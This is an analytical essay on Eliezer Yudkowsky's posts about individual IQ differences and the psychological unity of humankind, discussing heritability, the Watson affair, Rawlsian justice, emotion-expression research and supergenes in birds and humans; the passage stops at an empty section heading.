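# Yudkowsky on individual IQ differences and the psychological unity of humankind

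## What "Why Are Individual IQ Differences OK?" argues

"Why Are Individual IQ Differences OK?" is a short post about fairness by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence. He published it on 26 October 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning written mainly by him and the economist Robin Hanson. In the post, he asks why most people treat inborn differences in intelligence between individuals as normal, yet find the idea of such differences between races horrible. Eight months later he published "The Psychological Unity of Humankind" on the same blog. There he argues that evolution has given all humans nearly the same mental machinery, which limits how deeply their minds can differ.

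An IQ (intelligence quotient) is a score on a set of mental tests, scaled so that the average of a reference population is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as rotating shapes in the mind. The g factor is a statistical factor that summarises these correlations. It cannot be used on its own to determine what in the brain produces them, or whether any single thing does. An allele is one of the alternative versions of a gene found in a population.

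Heritability, in its broad form, is the share of a trait's total variance within a given population that goes with genetic differences (V_G/V_P). It depends on the environment as well as on genes. If every child in a city went to equally good schools, the environmental variance would shrink and the heritability of test scores would rise, although nobody's genes had changed. The biologists Lala and Feldman (2024), in *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, put the standard estimates for IQ at 0.5 to 0.8, and at 0.29 to 0.42 in models that allow for parents passing on culture as well as genes. They stress that neither range is evidence about the causes of differences between groups. A highly heritable trait can also change. Average IQ scores in the United States rose by 18 points between 1947 and 2002, far too fast for genetic change to explain.

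### The Watson affair

A newspaper interview with James Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, prompted the post. On 14 October 2007 The Sunday Times of London quoted him as "inherently gloomy about the prospect of Africa". He said that social policy assumed Africans' intelligence was the same as "ours", but that testing suggested otherwise. He apologised, but Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, the New York research centre where he was chancellor, suspended him, and he retired a week later, as Ritter (2025) recounts in *James D. Watson, scientist who co-discovered DNA's double-helix shape, dies at 97*. Yudkowsky refers to the controversies that got Watson "fired", which is not quite right, as a blogger had pointed out in Scientific American's *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory has suspended James Watson* (2007). In 2019 Watson said on television that his views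 had not changed, and the laboratory revoked his honorary titles.

Yudkowsky takes no position in the post on whether racial groups differ in average intelligence, or why. The American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG, 2007) called Watson's comments "tragically misguided and without scientific foundation", and Lala and Feldman find no scientific evidence of substantial genetic differences in intelligence between races. Kleman, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk*, explain why current methods cannot reliably establish such a difference for a trait that many genes affect. Two populations can differ in allele frequencies at many places in the genome while the effects cancel out, and the genetic scores that might settle the question also reflect differences in environment. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral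 Phenotypes* also reports that scores built on European samples keep only about 24 per cent of their predictive power in people of African ancestry.

### The argument

Idang Alibi, of Abuja in Nigeria, responded to Watson in a column. He accepted Watson's claim as self-evident, and spent much of the column lecturing on responsibility and reproaching Black people for the way they have organised their societies. But he also wrote that God has given intelligence "in equal measure to all his children", whatever the colour of their skin. Yudkowsky noticed that the remark about colour is unnecessary, since a just God would presumably give every child an equal share.

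Yudkowsky argues that only individuals have brains, so only individuals can suffer or miss a fair chance in life. Hence "a group injustice has no existence apart from injustice to individuals". His examples of disadvantages that affect people before they have made any choices are genes, Down's syndrome and lead-based paint. The paint damages the brains of small children, who did not choose their apartment, and at first nobody knew it was dangerous. A child harmed this way has lost just as much whatever the colour of their skin. He concludes that anyone who would be horrified to learn that one race was disadvantaged in such a way should already be horrified, because a great many individuals plainly are.

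The title is easy to misread as a defence of group differences. A reader could resolve the inconsistency the other way, by becoming as relaxed about differences between races as most people are about differences between siblings. Yudkowsky rules this out with a further premise, that being "screwed before you even start" is an outrage in itself, whatever the cause. Much of the argument depends on this premise, which he states with a good deal of feeling but hardly defends.

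Yudkowsky makes two guesses about why so few people share his reaction. The first is that religious believers may sense a threat to the idea of a just God, since they can explain away a child born without legs but not a child who could never understand calculus. He concedes that this doesn't explain why race should make matters worse. He expects biotechnology or nanotechnology to repair deficits in intelligence eventually, and his second guess is that people who don't expect this look away from an unfairness they think is permanent. This is plausible, though he cites no evidence for it. It also doesn't explain why people react differently to claims about race. An inherited gap between races would be as hard to repair as one between two brothers, yet people fight about the racial claim instead of looking away from it.

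### Objections

One commenter under the post thought Yudkowsky had missed the main cause of the uproar. In the commenter's view, people who object to claims like Watson's worry less about how terrible the claims would be if true than about how others would behave if they believed them.

History gives them reason to worry. Watson's own laboratory, Cold Spring Harbor, housed the Eugenics Record Office from 1910 to 1939, according to Scientific American's *Nobel Scientist Quits in Wake of Scandal*. Harry Laughlin, one of the office's directors, helped draft a measure that nearly twenty states adopted, and doctors forcibly sterilised thousands of people under it. *Confronting Scientific Racism in Psychology* (Bird, Jackson and Winston, 2024) describes how a former president of the American Psychological Association worked with segregationists in the 1960s, and how the man who killed ten Black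 people in Buffalo in 2022 cited research on race and intelligence in his manifesto. Geneticists have begun to examine their own part too. For the American Society of Human Genetics' *Facing Our History Building an Equitable Future* (2023), an expert panel asked how far research in human genetics had promoted scientific racism.

This history is consistent with the premise that only individuals suffer, since the people whom eugenicists sterilised were individuals, but it weakens the inference that skin colour makes no difference. A claim that a race has low intelligence harms everyone whom others assign to that race, including its cleverest members, whereas a claim about one man harms at most him and those close to him. Yudkowsky grants that race makes an obvious political difference, and his best answer is that he is weighing the deficit itself, not the danger of talking about it. The hope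 of a technical remedy is also uncomfortably close to this history. According to Scientific American, Watson had promoted genetic screening and engineering as a possible cure for "stupidity". Raising the abilities of people who already exist is very different from deciding who should be born, but Yudkowsky does not draw the distinction.

Yudkowsky considers a deficit caused by genes as unfair as one caused by lead or neglect, and thinks it gives as much reason to act. His premise leads to the opposite conclusion from that of the philosopher Neven Sesardic, whom Bird and colleagues quote. Sesardic wrote in 2005 that if biology proved to be the cause of racial inequalities, "the most compelling reason to fight these inequalities would disappear". Someone who held Yudkowsky's view could not use a genetic finding as an excuse for indifference, but many people do not hold it.

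Another commenter raised the misuse of averages. In principle, the average of a group is evidence about a member of whom one knows nothing else, and it should count for less as one learns more about the person. Suppose that graduates of one school score 10 points higher on average than graduates of another, and that the test has a reliability of 0.9 within each school, meaning that nine tenths of the variation in scores reflects real ability and the rest is noise. The best estimate of an applicant's ability is then

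0.9 × (own score) + 0.1 × (average of the school).

Two applicants with identical scores end up 0.1 × 10 = 1 point apart. The commenter feared that real people would go beyond one point and judge individuals by their group in harmful and oppressive ways. Readers discussed the worry again in *[SEQ RERUN] Why Are Individual IQ Differences OK?* on LessWrong, the forum that later became the home of Yudkowsky's posts. One imagined an employer who marks down a Black applicant's exceptional exam result because of race. Another observed that employers who rank applicants by university face no comparable outrage.

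Even the correct one-point adjustment disadvantages a person because of other people's scores. If only individuals count, this is still a harm to an individual, and it arises only where people sort one another into groups. Greenspan (2022), in *Genes, Heritability, 'Race', and Intelligence*, objects at an earlier step. He sees no compelling scientific reason to put much effort into comparing the average intelligence of groups whose boundaries nobody can define. This conclusion fits Yudkowsky's individualism fairly well.

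The political philosopher Iris Marion Young offers a deeper challenge in *Equality of Whom?* (2002). She argues that comparing individuals one at a time shows who is worse off but seldom why. Comparing groups can show that the same kinds of people meet the same barriers in schooling, housing and work, and that many institutions produce those barriers together without any single wrongdoer. In *Status Inequality and Social Groups*, Young discusses a related legal argument by Owen Fiss, who holds that the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection goes beyond banning discrimination and concerns harm to a group's status.

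Yudkowsky could accept part of this, since comparing groups may be the best way to detect harm even though the harm falls on individuals. *Social groups and normative individualism* treats the same difficulty as an open problem in political philosophy, because theorists need to talk about groups to describe social injustice, but it is far from clear in what sense a group can count morally. The point about causes is harder for him to accommodate. People who fall behind because of how their society works have a complaint against that society, but it is less clear whom a child has a complaint against when the cause is an unlucky draw of alleles.

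### Rawls, Harden and the natural lottery

The political philosopher John Rawls would have answered "nobody". He wrote that the natural distribution of talents is "neither just nor unjust". It is a fact, and justice concerns how institutions deal with it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he also wrote that no one deserves a greater natural capacity, which is Yudkowsky's starting point too. Unlike Yudkowsky, Rawls concluded that society should regard talents as a common asset, so that the gifted may gain from them only on terms that improve the situation of those who have lost out. He added that this does not mean one should eliminate the differences. Arneson, in *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice*, describes the idea behind this tradition more broadly, as compensation for bad luck, and counts a tendency to be intelligent as a matter of luck. That reading is much closer to Yudkowsky's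 view.

Yudkowsky and Rawls differ on whether a situation can be unfair when no one caused it. Yudkowsky declares God guilty of "a crime against humanity", but as an atheist he doesn't believe anyone committed it. A follower of Rawls can agree that the situation is terrible but deny that it is unjust.

Yudkowsky's reply would have to rest on his belief that the deficits can be repaired. Rawls wrote mainly about how to distribute what talent earns. If a treatment could raise a child's intelligence, institutions would decide which children received it, and by Rawls's test that decision could be just or unjust. Until such a treatment exists, the two views imply much the same conduct towards people who were unlucky in the intelligence they were born with, but Yudkowsky's gives a stronger reason to look for a treatment.

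Kathryn Paige Harden, a behaviour geneticist at the University of Texas, is closer to Rawls in *The Genetic Lottery* (2021). She accepts that genetic differences between individuals help cause differences in education and income, treats those genetic differences as unearned luck, and argues for arranging society to benefit those with the worst luck. She does not extend the causal claim to gaps between races. Lala and Feldman object to her causal language. In the largest study they discuss, a score that adds up the estimated effects of many alleles explains 11 to 13 per cent of the variation in educational attainment among people of European ancestry. Part of that reflects the environments their parents made for them. In a sample of African Americans, the same score explains 1.6 per cent.

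If Lala and Feldman are right, Harden's case loses some of its factual support, but Yudkowsky's moral argument is barely weakened. Although he calls the evidence for a hereditary component in intelligence airtight, children don't choose their parents' books and habits any more than their parents' genes, and he already includes lead paint in his list of causes.

### One humanity, all in the same boat

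Yudkowsky makes no argument from evolution in the 2007 post. He does not mention sexual recombination, the reshuffling of two parents' genes in each child, which his later case for the unity of human minds depends on.

An older text may at first seem to connect the two themes. In December 2001, Yudkowsky wrote to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group enthusiastic about overcoming human limits through technology, to protest what he saw as rising xenophobia there. In *One humanity, all in the same boat*, Yudkowsky (2001) said that humanity is one species and one faction, and that an American programmer's happiness should weigh no more than an Indian programmer's. He described both as "evolved biological organisms". He added that it does not matter who has an IQ of 130 and who has 90 today if both can reach 180 in a few years.

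Yudkowsky already believed in the equal worth of individuals and hoped for a technical remedy in 2001, six years before the post on Watson. He considered unequal intelligence temporary in both years, but in 2001 this meant that it hardly mattered, and by 2007 it was what let him bear to look at a horror. The 2001 message contains no evolutionary argument either. Oysters evolved too, and Yudkowsky gives no reason why evolution should have made the two programmers alike.

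Lee Daniel Crocker (2001) replied to Yudkowsky on the list the next day. He expected technology to make humans diverge, even into separate species, until today's racial differences looked trivial by comparison. His reply exposes a gap in the message. Unless something keeps the minds of a species alike, shared humanity might be a temporary accident that technology or even ordinary evolution could undo. Yudkowsky proposed such a mechanism in a chapter on AI risk that he drafted in 2006, and again in "The Psychological Unity of Humankind" in June 2008. He took it from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides.

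## The case that all humans share one mental design

Every person has a unique combination of genes, yet one anatomy textbook describes everybody. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argued that human minds also share one design. They granted that people differ genetically in tens of thousands of ways, but held that these differences mostly affect how strongly or how readily the parts of a mind work, and hardly ever which parts a person has.

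The psychological unity of humankind is the thesis that all humans share the same complex mental adaptations. A complex adaptation is an evolved mechanism, such as an eye, that needs many genes working together. The thesis does not imply that everyone thinks alike or is equally clever. Similarly, two people's eyes have the same design even if one person is short-sighted.

### Why complex machinery becomes universal

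A single gene cannot specify an organ. According to Tooby and Cosmides, the female reproductive system, with its womb, milk glands and hormone receptors in the brain, needs thousands of genes acting together. They expected mental mechanisms to be complex too, partly because AI researchers had discovered how much a program must contain to move a few blocks around.

Sexual recombination tends to break up such a set of genes, because each child receives a random half of each parent's genes. Tooby and Cosmides imagine a species in which only females carry the genes for female organs and only males carry the genes for male ones. Their children would inherit a random mixture and could not develop properly as either sex. A mechanism with many parts survives this reshuffling only if nearly everyone carries the genes for every part, because then it hardly matters which copies a child receives.

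Suppose a mechanism needs n genes, each carried by a share p of the population, and having one makes a person no more likely to have another. The share of people with all n genes is then pⁿ. In the draft of his chapter on AI risk, Yudkowsky (2006) used ten genes at 50 per cent, which gives 1 in 1,024. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* he used six genes at 10 per cent, which gives one in a million. Larger mechanisms need genes that are far more common than in these examples.

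| Genes needed | Share of people with each gene | Share of people with the full set |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 50% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 100 | 90% | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 100 | 99% | about 37% |
| 100 | 99.9% | about 90% |

For even half the population to have a working mechanism of 100 genes, each gene has to be present in 99.3 per cent of people. An individual with a rare set of genes could not pass it on reliably either. If one parent has a single copy of each of six rare genes and the other parent has none of them, a child has a (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64, chance of inheriting all six.

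The formula treats an incomplete set of alleles as worthless. That is reasonable for a mechanism that fails when a part is missing, but not for a trait that improves a little with each helpful allele. With such a trait, most people have a middling number of helpful alleles and a middling result, and no allele has to become universal quickly. Genetic studies of intelligence mostly find additive variation of this kind.

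Yudkowsky argues that a complex adaptation can arise, even though a full set of its genes is so improbable, because it evolves gene by gene. Just as a fur coat is an advantage only where the weather is reliably cold, a gene B that works only together with a gene A is an advantage only where A is reliably present. If B gives an advantage s to people who have A and none to anyone else, its average advantage is s multiplied by the share of people who have A. With s at 1 per cent, B's average advantage is 1 per cent when everyone has A, but only 0.1 per cent when one person in ten does.

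Chance easily wipes out a new mutation with so small an advantage. In a large population, its chance of spreading is roughly twice its advantage, so B's chance falls from about 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Usually, then, B spreads after A has become common, C spreads after B, and a mechanism with dozens of parts depends on genes that nearly everyone already has.

One reader objected in a comment on the 2008 post that B can spread even if only 20 per cent of the population has A, provided that B does no harm without A. Selection for B is then five times weaker, but not zero. The reader is right that A need not be nearly universal before B can spread, but this has less effect on the outcome. As B spreads, A becomes more useful, so both should keep becoming more common unless something holds one of them back. Frequency-dependent selection, in which a variant's advantage depends on how common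 it is, can hold one back.

Selection also removes the variation it acts on. An allele with a 3 per cent advantage needs about 300 generations to go from 1 per cent of the gene pool to 99 per cent, which agrees with Yudkowsky's "few hundred generations". Once nearly everyone carries the allele, other genes come to depend on it. A mutation that would improve it by itself may then disrupt those genes, so it can hardly change any more. Yudkowsky gives the example of the genes that lay out an embryo's body plan, many of which are the same in humans and fruit flies.

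### What can still vary

Tooby and Cosmides sort the variation in a machine into four kinds. Superficial variation, such as the colour of a car's radiator hose, has no effect on how the machine runs. Limited functional variation makes one part work slightly better or worse without affecting the rest. Disruptive variation changes a part so much that the whole machine stops. In the fourth kind, whole sets of matching parts differ together, as they do between two models of car or between male and female animals.

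Mutations are random, so they almost never change many parts at once in matching ways. Evolution therefore proceeds mostly by small functional changes to a design that already works, and we should expect living people to differ in the same small ways. No two stomachs have exactly the same size or shape, but all have the same basic structure and the same connections to other organs. In a later chapter, *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) point out that any page of the textbook *Gray's Anatomy* describes people from all over the world. Nobody can yet observe mental mechanisms so directly, so they infer from the body that human minds also share a basic structure. The inference is reasonable because the same genetic process shaped both body and mind.

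A trait can be inherited without being heritable. Humans inherit their two legs, but practically everyone is born with two, so genetic differences explain almost none of the variation in leg number, and its heritability is about zero. Tooby and Cosmides go further and treat high heritability as a sign that a trait is probably not itself an adaptation, since selection would have removed the variation in anything important. This holds only if selection has had time to finish and new mutations do not replace the variation as fast as selection removes it.

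On this view, heritability estimates of 0.5 or more for IQ are not evidence that clever people have mental machinery that others lack. The capacity to learn a language has a heritability near zero, even though it is one of the most elaborate things humans inherit. Yudkowsky distinguishes general intelligence from the g factor for the same reason. He regards general intelligence as a complex adaptation that all humans have and mice lack, while the g factor describes only how humans differ from one another.

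Tooby and Cosmides illustrate the point with aggression. If everyone has the same mechanism for regulating aggression, but the threshold that activates it varies genetically, some people will have a "shorter fuse" than others. A twin study would then find that aggressiveness is heritable, although the mechanism is universal. Such variation can look like a difference in kind. If two people have the same mechanism for learning to fear snakes, but only one of them needs much provocation to activate it, an observer may conclude that this person lacks the mechanism.

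Aggressiveness could be heritable even if everyone had the same mental mechanism for it. A universal rule such as "be aggressive when it is likely to work" would make strong people fight more often than weak ones. Because strength is partly heritable, aggressiveness would be too. Tooby and Cosmides call this "reactive heritability". A correlation between a gene and a behaviour therefore does not show where in the chain of causes the gene acts.

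Tooby and Cosmides favour the theory that disease explains why selection has left so much genetic variation. Parasites may go through nearly a million generations in the lifetime of one host, adapting to its proteins. If the host reproduced by cloning, the parasites would be just as well adapted to all the host's offspring. Sex gives each child a new combination of proteins. People with rare proteins have an advantage because most parasites have adapted to the common ones, so many alleles can persist.

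They compare the result to three houses with identical floor plans, one of wood, one of brick and one of stone. The residents notice little difference, but termites from the wooden house cannot eat the others. In the same way, human bodies can share a plan while their proteins vary. Some of this variation also affects the brain, producing small differences in talents, tastes and thresholds. Biologists still debate how far parasites explain sexual reproduction and genetic diversity. The argument from recombination does not depend on the parasite theory, however, because mutation would produce some variation even without disease.

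The theory also predicts that neighbours will differ a good deal, since people catch diseases from their neighbours. Tooby and Cosmides cite estimates that 85 per cent of human genetic variation lies within local groups, 8 per cent between tribes or nations of the same "race", and 7 per cent between "races". By this measure, two Swiss villagers differ about 12 times as much as the average Swiss genotype does from the average Peruvian one (85/7 ≈ 12).

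These figures are averages over many genes, taken one at a time, so they cannot show how far groups differ in a particular trait. Skin colour, for example, differs far more between continents than 7 per cent would suggest. Tooby and Cosmides write that models of a universal human nature "cannot participate in racist explanations". Their argument supports this for complex mechanisms, but it is weaker against claims about average differences between groups. In the 1990 article they call small local differences in quantities, such as the threshold for anger, "a possibility", though they think such differences would evolve slowly and only in stable, fairly isolated populations. Their argument therefore cannot settle the factual question Yudkowsky left open in his post on Watson.

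### Morphs and switches

Tooby and Cosmides argue that one species can have two complex designs, or morphs, such as male and female, because the two sexes carry almost the same genes. Men have the genes for building a womb, and women have nearly all the genes for building male organs. A genetic switch, which in humans is a single gene on the Y chromosome, selects which developmental program runs. Tooby and Cosmides identified it as the gene for a protein called the H-Y antigen, but geneticists have since traced the switch to another gene, SRY. The argument holds for either gene, because a single gene can pass through recombination intact.

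The environment can also act as the switch. Egg temperature determines the sex of alligators, and diet determines whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen. Tooby and Cosmides think that evolution should usually favour such cues over genetic switches, because a gene commits an animal at conception to a strategy that may not suit the place where it grows up. They suggest that violent treatment in childhood might permanently lower a person's threshold for aggression. People with the same inherited design can therefore develop lastingly different minds, and the thesis of psychological unity applies only to the design.

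Tooby and Cosmides allow that a genetic switch might produce human personality types that differ as worker ants differ from queens, though they expect this to be rare. As evidence, they would want to see a range of traits that vary together in a combination that makes adaptive sense. If the types are supposed to persist because each does better when it is rare, Tooby and Cosmides would also want a realistic model in which the types settle at the proportions found in the population. In 1990 they knew of no personality trait that met all these standards. They also dismissed the idea that a hundred cooperating genes might be inherited together as one block, or supergene, because nobody had observed one in humans.

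Yudkowsky takes a stricter position in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. He asks why a switch gene would persist in two versions when one of the two designs should outcompete the other. He calls the sexes "the single allowed exception" because neither can drive the other to extinction. Even here, he expects men and women to have different emotions only where selection has pulled the sexes in opposite directions. Otherwise, traits selected for in one sex also tend to appear in the other, which is why men have nipples.

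Yudkowsky also words the claim more strongly than Tooby and Cosmides. He writes that complex adaptations are "necessarily universal" in a species that reproduces sexually, while they write only that selection "usually tends" to make them "universal or nearly universal". Cosmides and Tooby (1995), in *From Evolution to Adaptations to Behavior*, limit this further to species whose members breed fairly freely across the whole population. The recombination argument supports these weaker statements better than it supports Yudkowsky's. It shows that recombination would break up complex designs built from uncommon genes, but it doesn't apply to a switch between two universal designs. To exclude such switches in humans, Yudkowsky must also claim that one design nearly always outcompetes the other, and he defends this with little more than his question.

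### Einstein and the village idiot

Yudkowsky concludes from this argument that there can be no X-Men, the comic-book heroes whose mutations give them elaborate powers. There can also be no breed of "New Humans" living among the old. Einstein, he writes, "must have had very nearly the same brain design as a village idiot", unless a mutation had knocked out part of the latter's brain. Einstein may have had a dozen fairly common alleles that happened to work well together. On average, each of his children would have received half of them.

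This is a claim about design, and it is little evidence of how much difference the dozen alleles made or how wide the range of human ability is. A commenter objected that real superhumans exist, such as a man who could withstand cold that doctors had thought unbearable. But the man had not acquired a new organ, and a mutation can produce a striking effect by changing one part of an existing system. Yudkowsky can accept the example, but by the same reasoning he has to accept that small genetic differences might have large effects on thinking.

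The exception for knocked-out parts may also matter more than it seems. Another reader suggested that humans have so many adaptations that most people could be missing several of the less vital ones. Someone else mentioned face blindness, an inability to recognise faces, which may affect about 2 per cent of people, many of whom learn to hide it. If there were 100 mental mechanisms, and each worked in 98 per cent of people independently of the rest, only 13 per cent of people would have the full set (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that most people could lack some part of the common design even if each part were nearly universal.

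### Human universals and facial expressions

Yudkowsky takes empirical evidence from the anthropologist Donald Brown, who compiled a list of traits found in every known culture. People everywhere tell stories, joke, make promises, keep secrets and become sexually jealous. An anthropologist who discovered a new tribe would have little reason to report that its members did these things.

Brown's list is weaker evidence for psychological unity than it looks. People everywhere cook, but explaining this doesn't require a gene for cooking, since fire and hunger are found everywhere and a good idea can spread. Shared mental mechanisms can also produce different behaviour in different circumstances, so a shorter list would have fitted the thesis too. Cosmides and Tooby criticise researchers who treat universal behaviour as the mark of evolution, and they recommend looking for common mechanisms beneath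 behaviour that varies.

Yudkowsky gives more weight to facial expressions. He writes that people in every known culture experience joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise and show them with the same expressions, and he calls this "a startling confirmation of evolutionary biology". The example is a good one because nothing obvious forces a happy person to raise the corners of the mouth rather than the eyebrows, so if people everywhere do it, common descent is a natural explanation.

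Later research casts doubt on the claim. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for those six emotions and cited a meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols of 76 studies and 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in only 22 per cent of the emotional episodes. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but most of the time they do something else. The review also found no good evidence that infants or people born blind reliably make the expected faces, though one might expect them to if the wiring needed no learning.

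The phrase "every known culture" is harder still to defend. In 2019, Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured the spontaneous facial movements of people in small, remote societies during emotional events. Researchers had mostly asked such people to pose expressions or label photographs. In the best-known posing study, the psychologist Paul Ekman asked members of the Fore people of Papua New Guinea to show how they would look in various situations, and American students then chose one of six emotions for each pose. The students picked the intended emotion for 73 per cent of the happy faces, 51 per cent of the angry ones and 18 per cent of the fearful ones, the last being about the same as the 17 per cent expected from guessing.

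When other researchers showed Ekman's photographs of the Fore to Trobriand Islanders, who also live in Papua New Guinea, the islanders chose his labels no more often than chance. They tended to see anger or threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners call fearful. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) likewise reports little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (2021) reports that when actors posed for detailed scenarios, only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately consistent expressions.

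Yudkowsky also has evidence on his side. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used neural networks to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. They found that the links between expressions and situations, such as weddings or sports matches, were about 70 per cent the same across 12 regions of the world. This agreement is impressive, though the videos cannot show what people felt, and cultures that share videos online have also had many chances to learn from each other. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024), Brooks, Kim and colleagues had 5,833 people in six countries imitate and rate expressions from thousands of photographs. Using a neural network, they found 28 distinct dimensions of meaning, so six basic emotions seem to be too short a list.

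Yudkowsky's claim about faces was therefore much too strong, and it is no longer a startling confirmation of psychological unity. But the variation does little to weaken the thesis, because the researchers who studied the Hadza explain their findings by cultural learning rather than genetic differences in how brains work. Nobody has found a people who lack the muscles for smiling. The best evidence for the thesis is still the arithmetic of recombination and the uniformity of human anatomy, neither of which depends on the Fore and Americans making the same face when afraid.

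## The case for inherited differences in mental design

Both sides accept that recombination breaks up combinations of genes. Critics of psychological unity argue that evolution can get around this problem, as it has in several animal species, and that differences too small to count as a new design can still matter a great deal.

### How common gene A has to be

A gene B that depends on a gene A may do harm in people who lack A. Suppose that B gives an advantage s to people who have A and imposes a cost c on people who lack it. If a share p of the population has A, B's average advantage is

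ps − (1 − p)c,

which is positive when p is greater than c/(s + c). With s at 5 per cent and c at 1 per cent, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17 per cent. Just above it, B gains so little that chance will usually eliminate it, but when half the population has A, B gains 2 per cent. Yudkowsky's premise that A must first be nearly universal is right only if B does serious harm without it. With a cost of 5 per cent and a benefit of half a per cent, 91 per cent of people would need to have A.

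Both genes will usually still become universal. But suppose something keeps A at 30 per cent indefinitely. B's average advantage is then 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 per cent in every generation, so B spreads until everyone has it, including the 70 per cent who lack A and have no use for B. Genes C and D can spread the same way. Everybody then inherits nearly the whole mechanism, and A acts as a genetic switch that determines who develops it. Tooby and Cosmides already allow for such switches.

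If something keeps A at 10 per cent instead, B does more harm than good on average and should disappear. But B can survive if it lies so close to A on the same chromosome that recombination rarely separates them. Nearly everyone with B then also has A, so B is an advantage however rare the pair is. Two genes linked in this way form a small supergene. Supergenes are a serious problem for Yudkowsky's argument because they hold together the kind of gene set he expected recombination to scramble.

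### Ruffs and sparrows

The ruff, a wading bird of Europe and Asia, has three kinds of male, and each male belongs to one kind for life. Independents fight over small display courts. Satellites have pale plumage, display submissively beside an independent, and mate when he is distracted. Faeders are small, look and behave like females, and sneak copulations. According to *Distinct space-use patterns are associated with alternative reproductive tactics in lekking ruffs* (2026), satellites make up 10 to 20 per cent of wild ruffs and faeders 1 to 2 per cent.

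Loveland, Zemella and colleagues (2025) explain in *A single gene orchestrates androgen variation underlying male mating morphs in ruffs* that a supergene of about 100 genes causes the difference. It arose about 3.8 million years ago, when a stretch of chromosome flipped. The reversed stretch can rarely exchange genes successfully with a normal one, so it passes from parent to chick almost intact. The satellites' version formed later, from one of these rare exchanges. Loveland and colleagues date that exchange to 70,000 years ago, whereas *How inversion variants can shape neural circuitry* (2022) dates it to about 500,000 years ago.

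The white-throated sparrow of North America has a much larger supergene. Jeong, Baran and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic molecular evolution of a supergene with suppressed recombination in white-throated sparrows*, describe a chromosome rearrangement that is 2 to 3 million years old and affects more than 1,000 genes. Birds with one copy have white stripes on the head, are more aggressive and mate more often outside the pair. Birds without it have tan stripes and put more effort into raising chicks. Fewer than 1 per cent of breeding pairs consist of two birds of the same kind. Since half the chicks of a mixed pair inherit the rearranged chromosome, both kinds stay common.

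Yudkowsky expected the better of two designs to replace the other, with the sexes as the only exception. But satellites can't replace independents, because a satellite needs an independent to display beside, just as males can't replace females. Falk (2026), in *Sexes Are Polymorphisms*, argues that no genetic, developmental or evolutionary principle separates the sexes from other morphs. If he is right, Yudkowsky's "single allowed exception" is one example of a more general phenomenon.

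It is harder to say whether the morphs have different mental machinery. In ruffs, much of the hormonal difference comes from an enzyme that all males have, which converts testosterone into a weaker hormone. Loveland and colleagues found that its gene was more active in the blood and several brain regions of satellites and faeders than in those of independents. In laboratory tests, the faeders' version of the enzyme processed testosterone more than three times as efficiently as the independents' version, and changing a single amino acid in the independents' version doubled its efficiency. The testes of satellites and faeders contained seven to eight times as much testosterone as those of independents, although their blood contains much less.

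The evidence from sparrows is similar. Merritt and colleagues (2020), in *A supergene-linked estrogen receptor drives alternative phenotypes in a polymorphic songbird*, reduced the activity of the gene for one oestrogen receptor in sparrows of the aggressive kind, which then began to behave like the milder kind. They must therefore have already had most of the machinery for the milder behaviour. In the Gouldian finch, red-headed birds are more aggressive and less parental than black-headed ones. Zhao and Madison (2025), in *Head Color Morph‐ and Sex‐Specific Differences in Follistatin Gene Expression*, link the difference to a small stretch of DNA near a single gene.

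These results favour shared machinery with different settings, but do not prove it. Merritt and colleagues showed that the aggressive sparrows need the receptor gene to behave as they do, but other differences may also contribute. In faeders, 87 of the 97 supergene genes that Loveland and colleagues could measure were more active in one version than in the other. Neither group reports a mechanism whose genes only one morph carries. Even so, a hundred genes whose versions have evolved together for millions of years are a much larger difference than the slightly "smoother feathers" to which Yudkowsky compares individual differences. Supergenes refute his statement that complex adaptations are "necessarily universal", though the birds still seem to share nearly all their parts.

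### A possible human supergene

More than thirty years after Tooby and Cosmides dismissed the idea of human supergenes, Campoy, Puig and colleagues (2022), in *Genomic architecture and functional effects of potential human inversion supergenes*, still knew of "practically no described cases". Their best candidate is a reversed stretch of about 900,000 DNA letters at 17q21.31, on chromosome 17. Sridharan, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent structural variation and recent turnover at the 17q21.31 locus*, estimate that the two versions of the region separated about 2.38 million years ago, making them about as old as the sparrows' supergene.

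Campoy and colleagues found associations with 64 traits. People with the reversed version tend to have smaller brains, more neuroticism and lower cognitive ability. They also tend to have a lower risk of Parkinson's disease, a weaker grip and more red blood cells.

People with the reversed version of the region do not look much like a morph. *Chromosomal inversion polymorphisms shape human brain morphology* (2023) gives that version a frequency of about 20 per cent in Europe, so roughly 36 per cent of Europeans have at least one copy (1 − 0.8²). If they differed from their neighbours as satellites differ from independents, people would presumably have noticed. Tooby and Cosmides would also require the traits to make adaptive sense together, which they do not. It is hard to think of a strategy that calls for neuroticism, a weak grip and extra red blood cells. The reversed version also makes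 the region prone to deletions that cause intellectual disability, but these deletions break a mechanism rather than build an alternative one.

### Inherited personality types

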